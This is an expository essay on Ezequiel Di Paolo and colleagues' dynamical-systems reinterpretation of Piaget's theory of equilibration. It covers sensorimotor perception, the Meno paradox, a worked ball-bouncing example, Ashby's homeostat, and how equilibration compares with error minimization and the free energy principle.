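# Ezequiel Di Paolo's dynamical reinterpretation of Piaget's theory of equilibration

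## The problem of learning to perceive, and Piaget's theory

Equilibration is Jean Piaget's name for the process in which a child's ways of acting on the world become stable, fail in some situation, and then change until they are stable again. Piaget (1896–1980), a Swiss psychologist, is known mostly for his stages of childhood, but he subtitled his 1975 book on equilibration "the central problem of development". In *Learning to perceive in the sensorimotor approach* (2014), Ezequiel Di Paolo, Xabier Barandiaran, Michael Beaton and Thomas Buhrmann restated the theory in the language of dynamical systems, the mathematics of how the state of something changes over time.

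Di Paolo and colleagues were interested in Piaget's theory more for what it could add to the sensorimotor approach to perception than for what it says about children. According to that approach, perceiving takes skill, but its proponents had said little about where the skill comes from. Di Paolo and colleagues argue that Piaget's theory can explain this, and that the explanation resolves an old puzzle about how anybody can learn to perceive something new. They present their account as an outline of what a full theory will have to contain, with many details still missing.

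### Perceiving as a skill

The approach goes back to *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness* (2001), by the experimental psychologist Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë. They doubted that the usual idea of seeing, in which the brain builds an internal picture of the scene, could explain why seeing feels like anything. They proposed instead that seeing is a way of exploring the surroundings that depends on knowing how sensation changes with movement. These changes follow regular patterns for a given body in given surroundings, and O'Regan and Noë called the patterns sensorimotor contingencies.

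When someone looks straight at a long horizontal line, its image falls along a great arc of the eyeball, which appears straight on a flattened map of the retina. When the eye moves to a point above the line, the projection curves. But when the eye moves along the line, the image still covers exactly the same receptors, as long as the ends of the line are too far away to matter. This would be true even if the optic nerve were scrambled, because it does not depend on how the brain encodes the image. So a creature could detect straightness from the way its sensations respond to its movements, without ever forming a faithful picture of a line.

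Some contingencies come from the sense organ, such as blinking cutting off visual input but not hearing. Others come from the object, such as a round coin looking elliptical when tilted. O'Regan and Noë hold that seeing differs from hearing because of these contingencies, regardless of which nerve carries the signal.

A perceiver needs what Di Paolo and colleagues call mastery of the rules, and must be exercising it at the time. This mastery is practical, in that nobody can list all the distortions a convex surface goes through as the eye moves over it, but people notice at once when new glasses break the pattern. When they write that perception requires understanding, Di Paolo and colleagues mean this know-how, which a whole person uses to cope with a situation and which need not involve reasoning about objects. The people who wore inverting goggles in Ivo Kohler's studies had to rebuild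 know-how of this kind.

If perceiving is a skill, people who acquire a new skill should perceive in a new way. The most striking case is sensory substitution, in which a device turns a camera's image into a pattern of vibrations on the skin. One early version used 400 vibrators on the user's back. O'Regan and Noë report that in the first trials the camera stood still while experimenters put objects in front of it, and blind participants mostly failed to identify them. Once participants could steer the camera themselves, they began to identify the objects and to locate them out in the room rather than on their skin. After practicing with the vibrators on their back, they could switch to having them on their forehead without trouble. When the zoom suddenly enlarged the image, one well-trained user threw up his arms and jerked his head backward to avoid something that seemed to approach from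 the front, although the vibrators were on his back.

O'Regan and Noë count the contrast between the fixed and the steered camera as an empirical verification of their theory, but the comparison as they describe it does not separate the benefit of steering from the benefit of the extra views a moving camera supplies. Separating them would require a test in which somebody else moves the camera. Not everyone agrees that the users see, either. Paul Bach-y-Rita, who pioneered the devices, kept the word "see" in quotation marks, partly because pictures of people they loved did not move the users emotionally. But the users did learn to perceive something through equipment that at first gave them only a buzzing on the skin, and according to Di Paolo and colleagues, some had a sense of visual-style access to the world within days. Di Paolo and colleagues object that the sensorimotor approach takes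 such learning for granted, because it predicts that a new kind of experience will come with the new skill without explaining how people acquire that skill.

### The paradox

The gap is awkward because the theory seems to make learning impossible. In steps:

1. To perceive something, a person must already understand it, in the practical sense.
2. Something new is something the person does not yet understand.
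3. So nobody can perceive anything new.

The conclusion only rules out perceiving a new thing on first meeting it. It also rules out learning if we add the assumption that the way to come to understand a thing is to perceive it and deal with it. A skill theory can hardly reject that assumption, since the camera users acquired their skill by using the camera.

Di Paolo and colleagues trace the puzzle to Plato. In the *Meno*, Socrates admits that he has no idea what virtue is and invites Meno to look into it with him. Meno asks how Socrates will look for "a thing of whose nature you know nothing at all" (English text from the Perseids site), and how he would recognize it if he found it.

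The philosopher Adina Roskies draws the opposite conclusion from the same difficulty. If people do learn to perceive new things, they must be able to experience more than they understand, so the first premise is false. Her dissertation, *Enzo and Me* (2004), directs this argument at conceptualism, the view that people's experience contains only what they have concepts for. If a novice and a connoisseur taste the same 1982 Château Pétrus, the conceptualist has to say that their taste experiences differ, because the connoisseur has concepts such as "jammy" that the novice lacks. Roskies then asks how anyone could learn the concept of red. Presumably they would learn it by seeing red things, but for the conceptualist, seeing red things already involves concepts. If red is among them, the learner already had it. If only other concepts are, the learner must build red from those, as one might build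 "bachelor" from "male" and "unmarried", and red does not seem to be that sort of concept. The conceptualist must therefore conclude that red is innate rather than learned, along with every other basic perceptual concept, which Roskies finds biologically and psychologically implausible.

Conceptualists can resist this argument in the way Bill Brewer resists a similar one, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content*. He holds that seeing a shade just is entertaining a content that includes the concept "that shade", so the experience does not have to come before the concept. Roskies answers that a person can form the concept "that shade" only by attending to something already present in experience.

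Roskies's argument is about concepts, while Di Paolo and colleagues are writing about know-how, so the two do not directly conflict. One can accept that the novice experiences more in the wine than she can describe and still think that tasting is a skill that takes practice. But the same argument can be made about skills: either the learner had the skill all along or she assembled it from others. The Piagetian reply is that an old skill can also change into a new one. This reply succeeds only if Piagetians can show how that happens.

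Marjorie Grene, a historian of philosophy and philosopher of biology, had laid the groundwork for this reply. Mullins's *In Memoriam* connects her account of knowledge with her work on Michael Polanyi and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who both stressed the knowledge that people carry in their bodies and cannot fully state. Grene argued in 1966 that Meno's problem looks insoluble only if all knowledge has to be explicit. If knowledge comes in degrees, from what a person can put into words down to what shows only in everyday skills, a search can start somewhere between full understanding and total ignorance. Bradie's *Polanyi on the Meno Paradox* argues that Polanyi's version of the puzzle can be resolved without appealing to tacit knowledge. Even if Bradie is right, a second solution would not rule out Grene's, and the idea of degrees is hardly controversial for practical skills. Her answer lacks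 an account of how anyone gets from a lower degree of knowledge to a higher one.

### From the breast to the bottle

Piaget spent much of his career on that question. He wanted to know how abstract thought, including mathematics, could grow out of what infants do with their mouths and hands. His best-known example is feeding.

A newborn has a tendency to suck, which is not yet an ability to feed. When the baby takes the nipple and her sucking copes with it, Piaget speaks of assimilation: she handles some feature of the world with a scheme as it already stands. The scheme here is a sequence of coordinations, that is, patterns of sensing and moving that she can reliably use, each of which leads to the next. Piaget wrote such a sequence as

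A × A′ → B; B × B′ → C; … → A

The plain letters stand for what the baby does, and the primed letters for what she does it with. A is sucking and A′ the breast, B is swallowing and B′ the milk, and C is breathing and C′ the air. The × marks the meeting of the two sides, and the arrow marks what the meeting leads to. The sequence ends by returning to A, so it can run again. This return is its closure, and the baby succeeds when the cycle closes, without a parent or experimenter having to set the standard.

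The fit is usually poor at first. The baby has to learn to latch on, and over many feeds her sucking adjusts to the size, texture and shape of this particular nipple. Piaget calls this kind of lasting change accommodation. Equilibration is the continuing process of assimilation and accommodation that stabilizes her schemes against disturbance.

Then somebody offers her a bottle. Its teat has a different shape and feel, so the old routine works badly. She still starts from that routine because it is what she has, and with repetition it splits into two versions, one for the breast, beginning A₁ × A₁′ → B₁, and one for the bottle, beginning A₂ × A₂′ → B₂. The new scheme also lets her do things the old one did not, such as grasping the bottle and drinking from it in other positions.

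Toys pose a harder problem for the infant. Once she can bring objects to her mouth, she will sometimes try to suck a puppet, and she gets no milk however she adjusts her sucking. This failure leads her to separate things to suck from things that are no good for sucking but fine for grasping, moving or chewing, a distinction she could not have drawn before. Later, a thumb or a dummy may enter the sucking scheme and change the swallowing that used to follow, and when her teeth come in, the sequence may turn into repetitive biting. Di Paolo and colleagues tell this story to show how the notation works, not as data on whether real infants pass through these steps in this order.

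Piaget distinguished three kinds of equilibration, according to where the tension lies:

- Between a scheme and the world. The sucking scheme meets a bottle that it does not fit.
- Between one scheme and another. A baby who can both suck and grasp has two routines that may get in each other's way, and each has to adapt to the other. Piaget's notation for this is (A, B, C) ↔ (X, Y, Z).
- Between a scheme and the whole of what the child can do. This adds a hierarchy, because a single scheme now has to find its place in a larger organization.

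He worked out the first kind in far more detail than the other two, and so do Di Paolo and colleagues.

### Where the first schemes come from

Piaget accepts the paradox's first premise, the tie between perception and understanding, since he holds that a child perceives only what some existing scheme can assimilate. He rejects the second premise, or at least its all-or-nothing form. The bottle is new to the baby, but she can already partly assimilate it by sucking. She can start learning when something she knows how to do stops working, even if she does not yet perceive the bottle as a bottle. Because the disturbance occurs within her own activity, she has the skill to register it. She then changes what she does until the cycle closes again, and so acquires a skill that fits the new object. This also answers Meno's worry about recognizing the thing when one finds it, because the closing of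 the cycle is itself the recognition.

This only works for someone who already has a scheme to disturb. If every scheme grows out of an earlier one, there must be a first, and the paradox seems to apply to it. Di Paolo and colleagues address this in part of one sentence, where they write that learning starts from simple loops of sensing and moving that are either present at the earliest stages of development or arise by self-organization. For the second possibility, they cite work by Marques and colleagues (2013) on how reflexes can form out of spontaneous movement. Buhrmann (2014), in *Learning to perceive through equilibration*, a short notice about the paper on his own site, says simply that the earliest structures are already present at birth.

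The theory does move the problem back, but to a place where it is easier to deal with. A sucking reflex needs a history, in evolution or in the womb, but that history doesn't require the baby to have perceived a nipple beforehand, so the regress stops there. The theory still has to assume some innateness, though much less than Roskies says the conceptualist must, who has to treat red and every other basic perceptual concept as inborn. Most biologists would accept a few innate reflexes anyway.

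It is less clear that a reflex counts as understanding. If it does, the first premise requires very little, and the sensorimotor approach may have claimed little by tying perception to understanding. If it does not, a newborn at the breast either perceives nothing yet or perceives without understanding, which was Roskies's original claim. Di Paolo and colleagues can reply that a reflex is the lowest point on a continuous scale of understanding. They would still have to explain what qualifies a loop of sensing and moving for that scale, since the missile guidance system that O'Regan and Noë use to illustrate mastery also has such a loop.

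## Assimilation and accommodation defined as dynamics

Three of the four authors, Buhrmann, Di Paolo and Barandiaran, had already classified loops of sensing and moving in *A dynamical systems account of sensorimotor contingencies* (2013). They count a reliable pattern of sensing and moving as a sensorimotor coordination only if it contributes to what the agent is trying to do. By this test, a working missile guidance system has coordinations, and a broken one that flies in steady but useless curves has none. The test doesn't distinguish a missile from a newborn, because they leave open where an agent's goals come from. A year later, Di Paolo and colleagues used these definitions to restate Piaget's theory.

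### Agent and environment as coupled systems

A dynamical system has variables, which change from moment to moment, and parameters, which govern how the variables change. When someone bounces a ball, the variables include the speed of her hand, the pressure on her palm and the height of the ball. The parameters include how strongly her arm responds to a touch and how springy the ball is. Two systems are coupled when the state of each affects some of the parameters of the other. One can write this as

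dx/dt = F(x, y; R) and dy/dt = G(y, x; R′)

where x is the state of the agent, y the state of her surroundings, and R and R′ their parameters.

Buhrmann and colleagues divide the agent further. The surroundings act on the sensors, the sensors influence internal activity, internal activity drives the muscles, and the body's new position changes what reaches the sensors. They then distinguish four things that people had meant by "sensorimotor contingency", and illustrate them with someone squeezing a sponge between finger and thumb:

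- The sensorimotor environment is every way in which sensation could change with movement, given the body and the surroundings, such as the rise in pressure that comes with any tighter pinch.
- The sensorimotor habitat is the set of paths that a particular agent takes through those possibilities once her own responses close the loop, for instance if she tends to squeeze until she meets a certain resistance and then lets go.
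- A sensorimotor coordination is a reliable pattern within the habitat that serves a task, as when she uses this rhythm to tell soft sponges from hard ones.
- A sensorimotor strategy is an organization of coordinations that she prefers by some standard, which might be speed for a worker with thousands of sponges to sort.

Each step of a Piagetian scheme is a coordination, and the whole scheme, written O, is one kind of strategy. Other strategies need not be cyclical, because their standard of success can come from elsewhere, such as the organism's survival or the rules of a craft.

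### Two conditions for assimilation

In the dynamical version, A is a set of trajectories, meaning courses that the agent's sensing and moving can take over time. A particular push of the ball is a trajectory a, and A contains all the pushes that do the same job. Likewise a′ is what the ball does during one push, and A′ contains all such responses. Di Paolo and colleagues write a scheme as

O = A × A′ → B × B′ → C × C′ → A × A′

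Piaget's arrows led from A × A′ to B alone, as though the agent's next action came first and the world then answered it. Here each arrow leads to a joint state, because agent and world together produce what happens next. A assimilates A′ when two conditions hold:

- Stability: when a in A and a′ in A′ occur together, they keep each other within their sets.
- Transition: together they lead to some b in B and b′ in B′.

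Each coordination must be stable for a while and then give way to the next, while the cycle as a whole lasts. A hand that stayed in the pushing phase forever would never bounce anything.

An obstacle breaks the stability condition. In Di Paolo and colleagues' example, a ball is much heavier than usual, so the familiar way of pushing it no longer works. A lacuna breaks the transition condition. Someone bouncing a ball on a slope for the first time may push it well, but it doesn't come back to the same place.

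They add that the agent cannot tell whether the cause is inside her or outside. She experiences only the effect, which is a loss of control or a familiar action that no longer leads where it used to. So "obstacle" and "lacuna" describe what has gone wrong between agent and world, and either can start in the agent or in the world.

### A ball that comes back too low

The following case is a constructed illustration that extends their ball-bouncing example, with numbers from elementary physics and no allowance for air resistance. Pushing a ball down at speed u has the same effect as dropping it from an extra height of u²/2g, where g is the acceleration of gravity. If the ball keeps a fraction r of its speed when it hits the floor, then from a hand at height h it will rise to

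r² (h + u²/2g)

The player holds her hand at 1 m and pushes the ball down at 3.4 m/s, which has the same effect as dropping it from 0.59 m higher. The ball keeps 0.8 of its speed when it bounces, so it would rise to 1.02 m if it didn't meet her hand first. Any push from 3.32 m/s up to the most her hand can absorb on the return would also work. All of these pushes are members of A because they keep the cycle going.

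Somebody then swaps the ball for one that keeps only 0.7 of its speed when it bounces. She pushes as before and it hits the floor as fast as the old one did, but it rises only to 0.78 m and her hand misses it. This is a lacuna, because the push and the fall were normal but the next stage did not follow. The original ball would also have risen only to 0.78 m if a tired arm had pushed it at 2.06 m/s, so she can't tell from the missed catch alone whether the ball is dull or her arm is weak. She could find out by trying the old ball again, so the claim that causes are hidden applies only to what she can learn from a single disturbance.

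If she changes nothing, the ball bounces lower each time and comes to rest. It returns to the cycle reliably only if some parameter changes. Such a change is called plastic, and accommodation consists of plastic changes that close the cycle again.

Di Paolo and colleagues describe the repair of a lacuna as follows. The pair (a, a′) used to lead to B × B′ and now leads somewhere else. After a plastic change, it leads to a new pair (b₁, b₁′). At least one member of this pair still lies outside the old sets, but the pair leads on to C × C′, so the agent is back in her cycle. If the old members of B and B′ still work, the sets simply grow:

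B₁ = B ∪ {b₁} and B₁′ = B′ ∪ {b₁′}

The sign ∪ means that the new member joins the old ones. The scheme is now O₁ = A × A′ → B₁ × B₁′ → C × C′ → A × A′.

Suppose B is meeting the ball at 1 m, and C is absorbing its movement and getting ready to push again. The new ball's low rise is b₁′, and the player can respond with b₁ by lowering her hand to meet it at 0.78 m. But her next push then starts from 0.78 m, and the ball rises only to 0.67 m. If she keeps the old push and always meets the ball at the top of its bounce, her hand settles near 0.57 m. The change at B has therefore also changed the conditions for A. Di Paolo and colleagues expect this to be common, since a parameter of a complex system will rarely affect only one coordination.

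She can also keep her hand at 1 m and push harder, at 4.52 m/s or more. In that case the new member belongs to A, and B does not change. The formula above covers only cases where an old a leads to a new b, but their general definition of accommodation also allows changes to A.

Accommodation doesn't always add to what the agent could already do. If she now pushes every ball harder, the original ball, pushed at 4.52 m/s, would come back to her hand at about 2.5 m/s instead of 0.6 m/s. If she can't absorb that speed, learning the new ball has left her unable to handle the original one, and she will have to relearn it.

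The solution is to split the scheme, as the baby did with breast and bottle, into O₁, a gentle push for the lively ball, and O₂, a hard push for the dull one. According to Di Paolo and colleagues, the agent may first come across O₂ while trying to return to O. O₂ may be unstable at first and grow steadier with practice, and the old scheme may change shape as the two adapt to each other. The player also needs a way to select the right scheme for the ball in front of her.

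She could instead pump up the ball. Piaget seems always to place the plastic change in the agent, but the equations allow it equally well in R′, the parameters of the environment. For example, people who are too cold to work outdoors put on warmer clothes, and walkers wear a trail into the grass without meaning to. Di Paolo and colleagues mention such cases but, for simplicity, consider only changes in the agent.

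The ideal endpoint is maximal equilibration, in which a scheme has already adapted to every obstacle and lacuna it could meet. Di Paolo and his coauthors call this state unattainable, yet their formal account starts from a scheme that has reached it. Both can be true only if "maximal" at the start means maximal for the conditions met so far. In that sense, the player's scheme was maximally equilibrated for balls that keep 0.8 of their speed, and the swap took her outside those conditions.

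A harder difficulty is that the two conditions fix how far each set extends, but not what makes pushing one stage and catching another. Di Paolo and colleagues acknowledge that this division must "somehow be pre-given". In the example, the ball's rise belonged to B′. If A′ had included the whole flight up to the next touch, a rise to 0.78 m would have fallen outside A′, and the same event would have been an obstacle. If B had been "meeting the ball" at any height, the player who lowered her hand would never have left her scheme. So whether she has accommodated anything depends partly on how somebody describes what she was doing. Some failures would be failures under any description, since nobody is bouncing a ball that lies still on the floor. But Di Paolo and colleagues want the closing of the cycle to be an intrinsic norm, one that comes from the agent's own organization, so they need to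 explain how the agent's activity, rather than an observer, marks off the stages.

### Must accommodation involve chance?

Di Paolo and colleagues conclude from these definitions that accommodation always involves some randomness. They start from a maximally equilibrated scheme, which by assumption already contains everything the agent can reliably handle. If she has a deterministic method of recovering from a disturbance, the cycle was always going to close, so she was assimilating the disturbance all along, even if she seemed to an onlooker to be struggling. A real disturbance is therefore one for which she has no such method. To accommodate it, she must search at random, or the world must respond at random to the changes she makes.

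Di Paolo and his colleagues apply the same argument to neural networks that learn without changing their connections. If such a network reliably returns to its cycle, they argue, it was never really disturbed, and the observer was watching over too short a time.

The first half of the argument is sound as a point about definitions, but having no sure method is different from acting at random. Suppose the player follows a fixed rule that involves no chance. Whenever the ball comes back low, she starts again from 1 m and pushes 0.2 m/s harder. With the dull ball, she succeeds on the sixth increase, at 4.6 m/s. With a ball that keeps only 0.2 of its speed, she fails, because she would need almost 22 m/s, which is faster than she can push it by hand.

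The player has accommodated the dull ball in Di Paolo and colleagues' sense, because her push has changed lastingly and now handles a ball that it did not handle before. They could reply that the rule was bound to work for this ball, so she had already assimilated it. But in a deterministic world, every recovery that happens was bound to happen, given the full state of agent and surroundings, so by this reasoning nobody could ever accommodate anything. If "guaranteed" refers instead to what her present skills ensure across the balls she might meet, accommodation is still possible, but the argument no longer requires randomness.

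Kronfeldner (2009), in *Darwinian 'blind' hypothesis formation revisited*, separates three ideas that people confuse when they call a search blind. Her distinctions concern how scientists find hypotheses, but they apply here too. In a random search, every trial is equally likely. In an undirected search, what would make a trial successful has no influence on which trials occur. In an unjustified search, nobody knows in advance whether a trial will work. A search without a sure method is unjustified, but it need not be random or undirected. The player's rule is an unjustified search that is neither, since a low ball makes her push harder.

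Di Paolo and colleagues soften their claim by saying that the randomness may be only partial statistical independence from the previous state. They refer to the psychologist Donald Campbell, who described creative thought as blind variation followed by selection. But according to Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, Campbell never required the variations to be random. Simonton equated blind with random in his own earlier work, a change he calls unwarranted. His list of methods that can produce blind variations includes systematic search, for which he cites Campbell, and he says none of the methods can guarantee success.

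They also argue that without random new schemes, a system could never go beyond its current laws of operation. But random selection also draws from a fixed range, and drawing at random does not enlarge that range. A learner goes further when the range of possible changes widens, or when the world responds in ways her skills do not yet cover. The dull ball's bounce, for example, can be new to her even though it is not random and obeys the same physics every time.

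### Ashby's homeostat

Much of this discussion draws on a deterministic machine by W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who wanted to know how a mechanism could adapt without anyone adjusting it. He called his answer ultrastability. In his 1960 definition, which Principia Cybernetica Web's *Ultrastable System* reproduces, an ultrastable system has two feedback loops. One runs quickly between the system and its environment. The other works slowly and intermittently, and changes the system's parameters only when certain variables, such as an animal's temperature or blood pressure, pass outside given limits.

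Ashby (1952) describes a machine that works this way, the homeostat, in *Design for a Brain*. Each of its four units had a pivoted magnet whose position controlled the current sent to the others. When a magnet swung about 45 degrees from the center, a switch moved to its next setting and changed the connections. The switches kept stepping until the magnets stayed near the center. The four switches had 25 positions each, which gave 390,625 possible combinations.

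Ashby compares the homeostat with an automatic pilot connected to the ailerons the wrong way round. The pilot turns a small roll into a larger one and keeps doing so to the end. The homeostat would also increase the roll at first, but only until the roll was large enough to trigger its switches. Once they reached a suitable setting, it would hold the plane level.

Ashby took the switch settings from a published table of random numbers. But once he had built the machine, the positions of its four magnets and four switches fully determined what it would do next. An observer watching only the magnets would see its behavior change for no apparent reason. Ashby used this to reconcile two views of organisms. He argued that people who call organisms determinate are describing all the variables, while people who say organisms change spontaneously are describing only the visible ones. Accommodation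 can likewise look like chance at the level of sensing and moving while being determinate when all the variables are included.

Ashby did not think that success was certain either. He quotes the biologist Herbert Jennings, who wrote that an organism under harmful conditions will keep changing its behavior until it finds a condition that brings relief, "provided such a condition exists". Di Paolo (2006) makes the same reservation in lecture slides on ultrastability. He writes that a system has adapted if it finds a new equilibrium, and puts the "if" in capitals.

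New patterns of movement can also arise in robots without randomness. Der and Martius (2015), in *A novel plasticity rule can explain the development of sensorimotor intelligence*, simulated a humanoid robot whose connections all began at zero. When it fell to the floor, the contact moved its joints slightly. Their learning rule amplified those movements, and after a long series of other patterns, the robot crawled forward. The physics and the rule were both deterministic. They argue that trying out commands at random would have been hopeless, because even with only five output levels for each of 18 motor neurons, there are about 3.8 trillion possible commands at every step, and the robot took 50 steps a second. This is not a case of accommodation in the full sense, because the robot had no disturbed scheme to restore.

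People may still search at random in practice. Di Paolo and colleagues cite Kohler's report that his goggle wearers recovered their ability to reach by making essentially random attempts. This is evidence that some people learn this way, but it cannot show that every learner must.

In both ultrastability and equilibration, a disturbance starts a change in parameters, and the change stops when the system regains stability. Both can also involve a standard inside the system. *Fungal Memory and Minimal Cognition* (2026) interprets Ashby's variables this way, as internal norms that a system reorganizes itself to preserve. Di Paolo and colleagues still find ultrastability too crude for their purpose because it does not build on what the agent already knows.

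One of Ashby's own demonstrations supports them. He reversed a connection in a stable homeostat unit, and the first new switch setting restored stability. When he reversed the connection again, the unit was back in its original situation, where it had once been stable, but it went through three bad settings before a fourth one worked. A Piagetian learner would have kept the old scheme alongside the new one, and she could also have learned from how she failed. A player who sees the ball stop 22 cm below her hand knows roughly how much harder to push, whereas the homeostat's switch would have moved to the same next setting however far the magnet had swung past its limit.

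## How equilibration differs from error minimization

A player who sees the ball stop 22 cm below her hand, and then pushes harder by an amount that depends on those 22 cm, is already doing something close to error minimization. In this kind of learning, a learner adjusts its parameters to reduce a measured gap between an output and a target or prediction. A common measure of the gap is the squared error, which is one example of a loss function:

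L(θ) = (y(θ) − y*)²

Here θ is a parameter, y(θ) is the output it produces and y* is the target. The learner changes the parameter a little in whichever direction lowers the loss:

θ ← θ − η · dL/dθ

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. For the dull ball, θ is the speed of the push, y is the height the ball reaches, and y* is 1 m. At 3.4 m/s the ball reaches 0.78 m, so the loss is about 0.05. With η set to 5, in units of meters and seconds, one step raises the speed to 3.78 m/s and the height to 0.85 m. The next step raises them to 4.07 m/s and 0.90 m, and after that the speed slowly approaches the 4.52 m/s needed to reach 1 m.

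Reward maximization replaces the target with a score. The learner tries something, collects rewards R₁, R₂ and so on, and adjusts its parameters to raise the total it can expect:

J(θ) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …]

In reinforcement learning, a player might get a point for each catch and nothing for a miss, without being told how low the ball was. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. Reinforcement learning overlaps with error minimization because a learner can treat an error as a negative reward. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) attributes this reading of prediction error to Tjøstheim and Stephens.

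### Four claims about open-ended learning

The contrast between equilibration and error minimization comes from what Di Paolo and colleagues say in their 2014 paper about open-ended learning, which is learning whose possible results nobody can list in advance. They never use the phrase "error minimization" themselves. They think an open-ended learner needs at least six things: coordinations that count as equivalent when they do the same job, coordinations that hold for a while and then give way to the next, some means of selecting a scheme, intrinsic norms for judging how equilibration is going, rich enough ways of changing its coordinations, and a way of readjusting the whole repertoire when one change disturbs the rest.

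Much of this list would also fit an error minimizer, but its norms raise a problem. Di Paolo and colleagues argue that a learner relying only on external norms, such as a designer's utility function, can learn only what those norms allow for. They accept that external norms can help, as when an apprentice improves under guidance, and they expect parents and language to matter a great deal in human learning. But when an external norm breaks down or stops applying, the learner needs some standard of its own, such as staying alive or closing a scheme.

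They say that the limit holds "by definition", which is too strong. If a designer awards a point for each catch, a learner may earn points with a backhand catch that the designer never imagined. The function fixes what counts as success, but not how to achieve it. The learner cannot get a new kind of success from it. If she starts rolling the ball along the floor, she earns no points, however good she becomes at it. A scheme for rolling would have its own standard, because it would have its own cycle to close.

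Di Paolo and colleagues also deny that learning means discovering structure in a space of perceptions and actions given in advance. In their view, the learner constructs new coordinations, many of which become possible only after she has acquired others, so the space grows as she learns. They compare this with the branching of species and with the immune system, which can make antibodies against virtually any invader. They borrow the biologist Stuart Kauffman's word "unprestatable" for a set of results that nobody can determine ahead of time.

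The comparison with antibodies supports a weaker claim than this. Antibodies are proteins, and a chemist could describe the space of all proteins up to a certain length without knowing which will be useful. Likewise, a physicist could specify every possible motion of the player's arm before she first picks up a ball. Nobody could list the skills she will build from those motions, but a program that adjusts a billion parameters to reduce an error also searches a space whose useful points nobody can list. Equilibration differs more clearly from error minimization when the variables themselves change, as when a baby's teeth come in or somebody hands the player a racket.

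Di Paolo and colleagues also regard the world as part of a coordination, not just a source of inputs to it. When a player bounces a ball, half of the activity is the ball's own movement, and the player does not have to compute the rebound for it to happen. The researchers conclude that learning is open-ended only because the learner can couple to a world whose physical possibilities have no predictable end.

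Calvo, Symons and Martín (2012), in *Beyond "Error-Correction"*, make a similar point about the body. They respond to the philosopher Andy Clark, who had built on Ashby's remark that "the whole function of the brain is summed up in: error-correction". Their example is the Yokoi hand, a prosthesis with soft gripping surfaces and artificial tendons. A single command makes it grip many different objects because its fingertips yield to each object's shape, which greatly reduces the need for control based on expectations. But Calvo and colleagues allow that agents with more complicated behavior probably need some error-driven control to learn. Error minimization can also involve the world, since the player's loss can come from real bounces of a real ball. So the claim about the world distinguishes equilibration from learning on a fixed set of recorded examples, but not from error minimization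 in general.

Finally, Di Paolo and colleagues cite an experiment by Kostrubiec and colleagues as evidence that the stability of a coordination, rather than detected errors, can guide learning. With the ball, this might work because pushes that make the next catch awkward tend to break the rhythm, while pushes that are easy to recover from get repeated. The player may then end up with a steady bounce without comparing anything to a target. But evidence that a learner detects no errors would not show that nothing is being minimized. A marble comes to rest at the bottom of a bowl without measuring how far away the bottom is, yet a physicist can correctly describe it as minimizing its energy.

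Di Paolo and colleagues still give errors a role in learning. They write that a perceiver can learn from the way she fails, and that directed learning could use gradients in her evaluation of her schemes, or the gap between a scheme's expected and actual outcomes. Such gradients and gaps are also the main components of the update rule for error minimization. They draw a parallel with reinforcement learning too, in which an agent must divide its efforts between exploring new actions and exploiting known ones. They relate this to the balance between accommodation and assimilation, and compare maximum expected reward to maximal equilibration.

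*PISA* (2025) describes a memory system for AI agents that combines Piaget's theory with an error signal. By default, the system assimilates new material to its existing schemas. When task failures accumulate, it revises the schemas, which takes more resources. Errors can therefore drive a cycle of assimilation and accommodation, and in this system the tasks determine what counts as an error.

### Closure as a loss

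One can also write closure itself as a loss. If C is 1 when the cycle breaks and 0 when it closes, and the learner reduces the average of C over many attempts, then equilibration is error minimization with a target of no broken cycles. This average can supply a gradient because, if the player's pushes vary a little, pushing slightly harder on average will change the share of bounces that fail.

If the player copes with the dull ball by lowering her hand, she succeeds by this closure loss but does worse by the 1 m target than when she first missed the ball. Her hand settles near 0.57 m and she stops missing, so C falls to 0. But the ball now rises only to 0.57 m, and its squared error from the 1 m target is about 0.19, almost four times what it was at the first miss.

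A designer could repair the target by replacing 1 m with the height of the hand, h, and letting the learner adjust both h and the push:

L = (y − h)²

The lower hand now counts as a solution, but so does resting the ball on the floor with a hand on top and never pushing, since y and h are then both zero. The designer can rule that out too, but only by building more of the definition of bouncing into the loss.

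Equilibration and error minimization differ in where the standard comes from and whether somebody has fixed the variables beforehand. They do not differ in mathematical form, since a suitable loss can express either. In the repaired loss, a designer decided that the gap between ball and hand matters, and that only the push and the hand may change. The Piagetian player takes her standard from a scheme she already has, and she might restore that scheme by pumping up the ball or using her foot, even if nobody had listed those options.

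Di Paolo and colleagues have not fully justified the contrast between equilibration and error minimization. If dividing a scheme into stages requires an observer, that observer has supplied part of the standard. Their equations also start from a fixed list of variables for the agent and her surroundings.

Writing down a loss function after the fact explains less than it may seem to. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) compares the free energy principle, which attempts to describe adaptive behavior as the minimization of a single quantity, to the principle of least action. A physicist can derive the path of a thrown ball from the principle of least action, but it "does not tell you how to throw a ball".

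### The free energy principle

According to this principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed, organisms act so as to minimize a measure of surprise. The surprise of a sensory state s is −ln p(s), where p(s) is the probability of that state for an organism of this kind. A fish on land is in a surprising state in this sense, whatever it feels. The organism cannot calculate surprise directly, because it would have to consider every possible cause of its sensations. It can work instead with the free energy:

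F = −ln p(s) + D

D measures how far the organism's estimate of the causes is from the best estimate it could make given s. D is never negative, so F is never smaller than the surprise, and keeping F low also keeps surprise low. The organism can lower F by improving its estimate or by acting, for example by eating when its blood sugar drops.

If everything organisms do minimizes free energy, so does equilibration. But proponents differ in how much they claim. *Self-Evidencing Through Hierarchical Gradient Decomposition* (2025) calls minimizing free energy a physical necessity for any system that persists as something distinct from its surroundings. *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020) says more cautiously that anything that reaches a nonequilibrium steady state "can be construed as" performing a simple kind of inference. In such a state, the system keeps changing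 as energy flows through it, but the probability of finding it in any particular condition stays the same.

In *Laying down a forking path*, Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer (2022) object to the steady state. They write as enactivists, who explain the mind through the activity by which living beings keep themselves going. They argue that organisms have a history, in the sense that change affects what an organism can do as well as what state it is in. Its parameters, its constraints and even the list of its variables change. Their examples include metamorphosis, the formation of habits and an infant's transition from crawling to walking. Accommodation is a change of this kind, so equilibration does not require a steady state and could not happen in a system that never left one. For example, once the ball player has learned to push dull balls at 4.6 m/s, such pushes are no longer rare for her, and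 the probabilities that describe her behavior have changed.

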